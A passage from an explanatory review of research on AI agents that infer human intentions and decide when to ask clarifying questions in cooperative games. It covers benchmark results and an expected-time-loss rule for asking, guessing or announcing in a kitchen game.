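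*Infer Human's Intentions Before Following Natural Language Instructions* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a revised version of the benchmark to test whether a model does better if it works out the intended task before choosing actions. The researchers trained small models of about five million parameters on it, and also prompted GPT-4 Turbo with background knowledge about the tasks. The table shows success rates.

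| Level | People | GPT-4 Turbo, acting directly | GPT-4 Turbo, intention first | Small model, acting directly | Small model, intention first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 82% | 80% | 78% | 89% |
| 2 | 80% | 25% | 36% | 55% | 74% |
| 3 | 40% | 13% | 18% | 36% | 52% |
| 4 | 30% | 9% | 17% | 38% | 43% |

Inferring the intention first helped in every row except GPT-4 Turbo's clear requests, where there was little to infer. This supports a separate interpretation stage like HLA's. But only 31% of GPT-4 Turbo's failures at level 2 came from inferring the wrong intention. Another 36% were planning failures, such as invalid actions, and 23% were redundant actions, such as handing over an object that was already in the right place.

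The small models that first inferred the intention beat people at levels 3 and 4, but that doesn't mean they understand people better. A program wrote the requests, and the models had trained on many examples of its patterns. Part of level 3 also can't be solved by reasoning, because the program worded requests as if the robot already knew the person's goal.

In the original human experiment, with everything in the room visible, players succeeded in 92% of level 1 episodes and 16% of level 4 episodes. The simulator allows a robot to ask for clarification, but Wan and colleagues disabled this for the human players because the models of the time couldn't ask. The players therefore had to guess when a command was ambiguous, and their 16% success rate at level 4 is a good argument for letting them ask.

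### "A red key" that should be two

An agent that infers the player's goal may decide that the command is wrong. In *Theory of Mind in Action*, Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025) tested this with an agent called Tomcat in the same key-and-gem puzzle. Of their 20 scenarios, eight had clear instructions, six had incomplete ones and six had ambiguous ones. They also had 52 students each play the agent's role in ten scenarios.

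Tomcat ran on three language models with two prompts. The basic prompt contained two solved problems and matched the information given to the students. The longer prompt contained seven examples with step-by-step reasoning. The table shows how often Tomcat identified what the person wanted with each model and prompt.

| Player in the agent's role | Basic prompt | Seven worked examples |
|---|---|---|
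| GPT-4o | 50% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60% | 80% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5% | 30% |
| Students | 80.4% | Not tested |

GPT-4o's improvement amounts to seven more scenarios out of 20. The examples may not account for all of it, because the longer prompt also included extra rules, including one to infer the desired gem even from unclear instructions. The gap between GPT-4o's 85% and the students' 80.4% is less than one scenario, so it doesn't show that the model was better than people.

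In one scenario, the person stands by a red door and says, "Give me a red key for this door?" A second red door blocks the way to the gem, so the helpful response is to bring two keys. DeepSeek-R1 fetched only the nearest key with both prompts and wrongly described the other as blocked by walls. It seems to have identified the need for a second key but misread the map.

Bringing two keys is right in the puzzle because the person can't reach the gem otherwise. Correcting a number this way is riskier in the cooking game. If two orders need onions and the player says "chop an onion", the player may be planning to chop the other one. An agent that always supplied what the orders needed would sometimes make a quantity error. The agent could instead chop one onion, as requested, and then offer to chop another.

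Tomcat also had to label each instruction as clear or unclear, which an agent would need to do before deciding to ask. The published precision and recall imply that GPT-4o, with the longer prompt, labelled all 12 unclear instructions correctly but also labelled five of the eight clear ones as unclear. With the basic prompt, it labelled all 20 as unclear. If it had asked about every instruction it labelled unclear, many of its questions to the player would have been unnecessary.

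### The case for asking

An agent can't infer a preference that nothing in the kitchen reveals. If someone asks a robot to pour coffee into "a mug", and the kitchen has a glass one and a ceramic one, the robot has to ask or guess. This example comes from *AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025), a text benchmark of 1,000 ambiguous kitchen tasks, each paired with a clear version.

The benchmark divides the ambiguous tasks by whether the robot should ask. In 42%, the answer depends on the person's preference, so the robot should ask. In 42.5%, common sense is enough. For example, a robot making a salad shouldn't ask whether to wash the vegetables. The other 15.5% involve safety, such as choosing a plate that can go in the microwave. The researchers expect the robot to work these out without asking too, though they consider an unnecessary question about safety more forgivable.

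Most of the tested methods produce a set of plausible actions and ask for help when the set contains more than one. KnowNo builds this set from the probabilities a language model assigns to its options, while LofreeCP samples the model repeatedly and relies mainly on how often each answer appears. The table shows how often three of these agents asked for help.

| Method and model | Clear tasks | Preferences | Common sense | Safety |
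|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended behaviour | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| KnowNo, GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| KnowNo, Llama 3 8B | 52% | 50% | 52% | 52% |
| LofreeCP, GPT-4 | 22% | 18% | 27% | 19% |

None of the three asked more often when a question was needed. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so we can't tell from the figures how well a current model would choose between guessing and asking. *AmbiK* also leaves out earlier conversations. It treats "Put the cup on the kitchen table" as ambiguous whenever there are several cups, even though a person who had just asked for the ceramic one would mean that one. In a cooking game, the previous command often makes clear what "one more" means, so a question would be a nuisance.

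Whether to ask can also depend on who is speaking. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a block-building game called Build What I Mean. Two simulated speakers, Pia and Lisa, each give 20 instructions, 12 of which leave out a colour or a number. Guessing that the missing detail matches the last structure built is always right with Pia, but right only four times out of 12 with Lisa.

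The builder earns 10 points for a correct structure, loses 10 for a wrong one, and loses 5 for asking a question. If p is the chance that a guess is wrong, guessing earns an average of 10 − 20p points. Asking earns 5 if the builder then gets the structure right, so asking is better when p is above 25%. The builder should never ask Pia, but should ask Lisa about nearly every incomplete instruction once it has learned what she is like.

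The last column below is an estimate based on these payoffs. It assumes that the reported accuracy covers all 40 instructions.

| Model | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Correct structures | Estimated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 73.1% | 184 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12.00 | 85.6% | 166 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.50 | 9.50 | 89.4% | 225 |
| Perfect builder that already knows both speakers | 0 | 12 | 100% | 340 |

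Gemini built more structures correctly than GPT-5.1 but probably scored lower, because it lost almost 60 points by asking questions of a speaker whose instructions didn't need clarifying. GPT-5.1 asked too few questions. It never asked Lisa anything, even though its confidence ratings reflected her unreliability. In a separate experiment without questions, it rated its confidence 0.6 points lower on a four-point scale when Lisa's instructions were incomplete than when Pia's were, the largest drop of the three models.

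These models are about a year old, and newer ones may ask more sensibly. The instructions also don't include phrases like "another" or "one more". Even so, the same idea would help a cooking agent, which could record how often it guesses wrong about a particular player. If a player's "one more" has always meant the last vegetable, the agent can stop asking what it means.

People seldom ask for clarification when a word like "that" is unclear. Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025), in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, studied about 100 text conversations in which one person told another what to build in Minecraft. The conversations contained 182 clarification questions and 40 ambiguous references of the kinds they examined. Only one of these references was even close to being the subject of a later clarification question. People asked more often when they were unsure about the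 task.

Many of the unclear references were harmless because the listener didn't have to act on them, as with "that" in "that is great". When the builder did have to act, people tended to build something and then check with a question such as "like that?"

Going ahead without asking sometimes wasted work. In one conversation, a builder was told to make "the same thing on the other side", went ahead, and later had to redo much of it. When the researchers gave a language model the same conversation, it asked whether the instruction meant a mirror image. A short question might have saved the human builder the extra work. The builder's instruction is much like "do it again" in the kitchen.

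### Evidence from games without a clock

None of these experiments measured how many seconds a question uses up in a game that keeps running. The partners in CLIPS take turns, and the person in *HandMeThat* stops work before the robot starts. The students in the Tomcat study reported spending 10 to 15 minutes on each scenario, long enough for at least six full games of Liu and colleagues' version of Overcooked. Build What I Mean deducts five points for each question, however long the answer takes.

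The success rates therefore don't carry over to a fast kitchen. The finding that words and movements together reveal more than either alone probably does carry over, although movements would be harder to interpret. A player who steps left in a turn-based puzzle is usually heading towards something, but in a cramped kitchen they may only be letting the agent past. The player's goal can also change whenever an order appears or expires, while CLIPS treats the goal as fixed.

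CLIPS also has to evaluate every possible goal and plan. The cooking game's short menu makes this less of a problem, but the program would still have to finish the calculation in a fraction of a second.

The reasoning behind the 25% threshold carries over best to the cooking game because it doesn't depend on turns or points. To use it there, the agent needs to measure how many seconds it would lose by asking or by guessing wrong.

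### When is a question worth the delay?

Let p be the chance that the agent's best guess is wrong, L the number of seconds lost if it is, and Q the number of seconds lost by asking. If the answer settles the matter, the agent should ask when

Q < p × L

The rule gives the same threshold for Build What I Mean. A question there takes 5 points off the player's score and a wrong guess makes the player 20 points worse off, so asking gives a higher expected score when p, the chance of guessing wrong, is above 5/20, or 25%.

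In the earlier kitchen example, the agent's best guess had a 31% chance of being wrong. Suppose that when the agent asks a question, it stands idle for five seconds while the player notices and replies. Chopping the wrong vegetable wastes six seconds, and making the wrong soup wastes 30. These times are again only illustrative.

| If the guess is wrong, the agent | Seconds lost, L | Expected loss from guessing, p × L | Cost of asking, Q | Better choice | Asking pays when p is above |
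|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chops the wrong vegetable | 6 | 1.9 s | 5 s | Guess | 83% |
| Makes the wrong soup | 30 | 9.3 s | 5 s | Ask | 17% |

If a command has only two possible readings, the more likely one is wrong at most half the time. Acting on it in a six-second job therefore wastes at most three seconds on average, so a five-second question is never worth asking, however unsure the agent is.

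A busy player may not answer. In Zhang and colleagues' burger experiment, most of the players who received messages found it hard to pay attention to them. An unanswered question takes time and still leaves the agent guessing, so if r is the chance of a reply, the rule becomes Q < r × p × L. If the player answers only half the time, the question about the soup saves 4.7 seconds on average but takes five, so it is no longer worth asking.

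A tight deadline is also a reason to guess. Suppose an order for a Bob Soup has 12 seconds left and the soup needs nine more seconds of work. A guess could still get the soup served in time, but a five-second question guarantees that the order expires, which leaves the team 20 points worse off than if it had served the soup.

Asking a question wastes much less time if the agent can do something useful while it waits. When a player says "Can you do it again?" after asking for two Cathy Soups, the agent has to make at least one more soup whether the player wants one or two. It can start that soup immediately and ask, "One or two?" while chopping. The player has several seconds to reply before the agent needs the answer, so the only real drawback is the interruption.

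### Start the job and say so

If the two readings begin with different steps, the agent can start on the more likely one and tell the player, "Chopping one more tomato." The player then needs to reply only if the agent guessed wrong. The Minecraft builders did something similar, but they spoke after finishing the work.

The next table compares the three approaches. It uses the same invented times and assumes that an announcement takes half a second of the player's attention. If the agent misreads the command, a player who notices the announcement corrects the agent after it has lost four seconds.

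| Situation | Guess silently | Ask and wait | Start and announce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable, player notices every message | 1.9 s | 5.0 s | 1.7 s |
| Soup, player notices every message | 9.3 s | 5.0 s | 1.7 s |
| Vegetable, player notices half the messages | 1.9 s | 5.9 s | 2.1 s |
| Soup, player notices half the messages | 9.3 s | 9.7 s | 5.8 s |

Announcing is much better than the alternatives for a soup but makes little difference for a single vegetable. Its advantage is that the player has to reply only when the agent is wrong. None of the studies above compared the three approaches with people in a real-time game, so we don't know how quickly players would object or how soon they would tire of announcements about every ingredient.

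The approach works best when the agent can easily abandon what it has started. Walking towards the tomatoes commits it to nothing. An extra chopped tomato takes up counter space but may be useful for a later order. Cooking a soup, however, ties up the pot for at least 15 seconds. A busy player may stay silent without agreeing, so if the agent still has serious doubts when it reaches the pot, it should ask before it starts cooking.

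When the agent announces its guess, it has to include the part that was unclear, so that the player can correct it. It should say "one more tomato" rather than "OK, one more". After "do it again", it should say which soup it will make and how many. HLA already starts work early and describes its plans in the chat, but it would also need to understand the player's reply, and it would have trouble with a correction such as "no, the other one".
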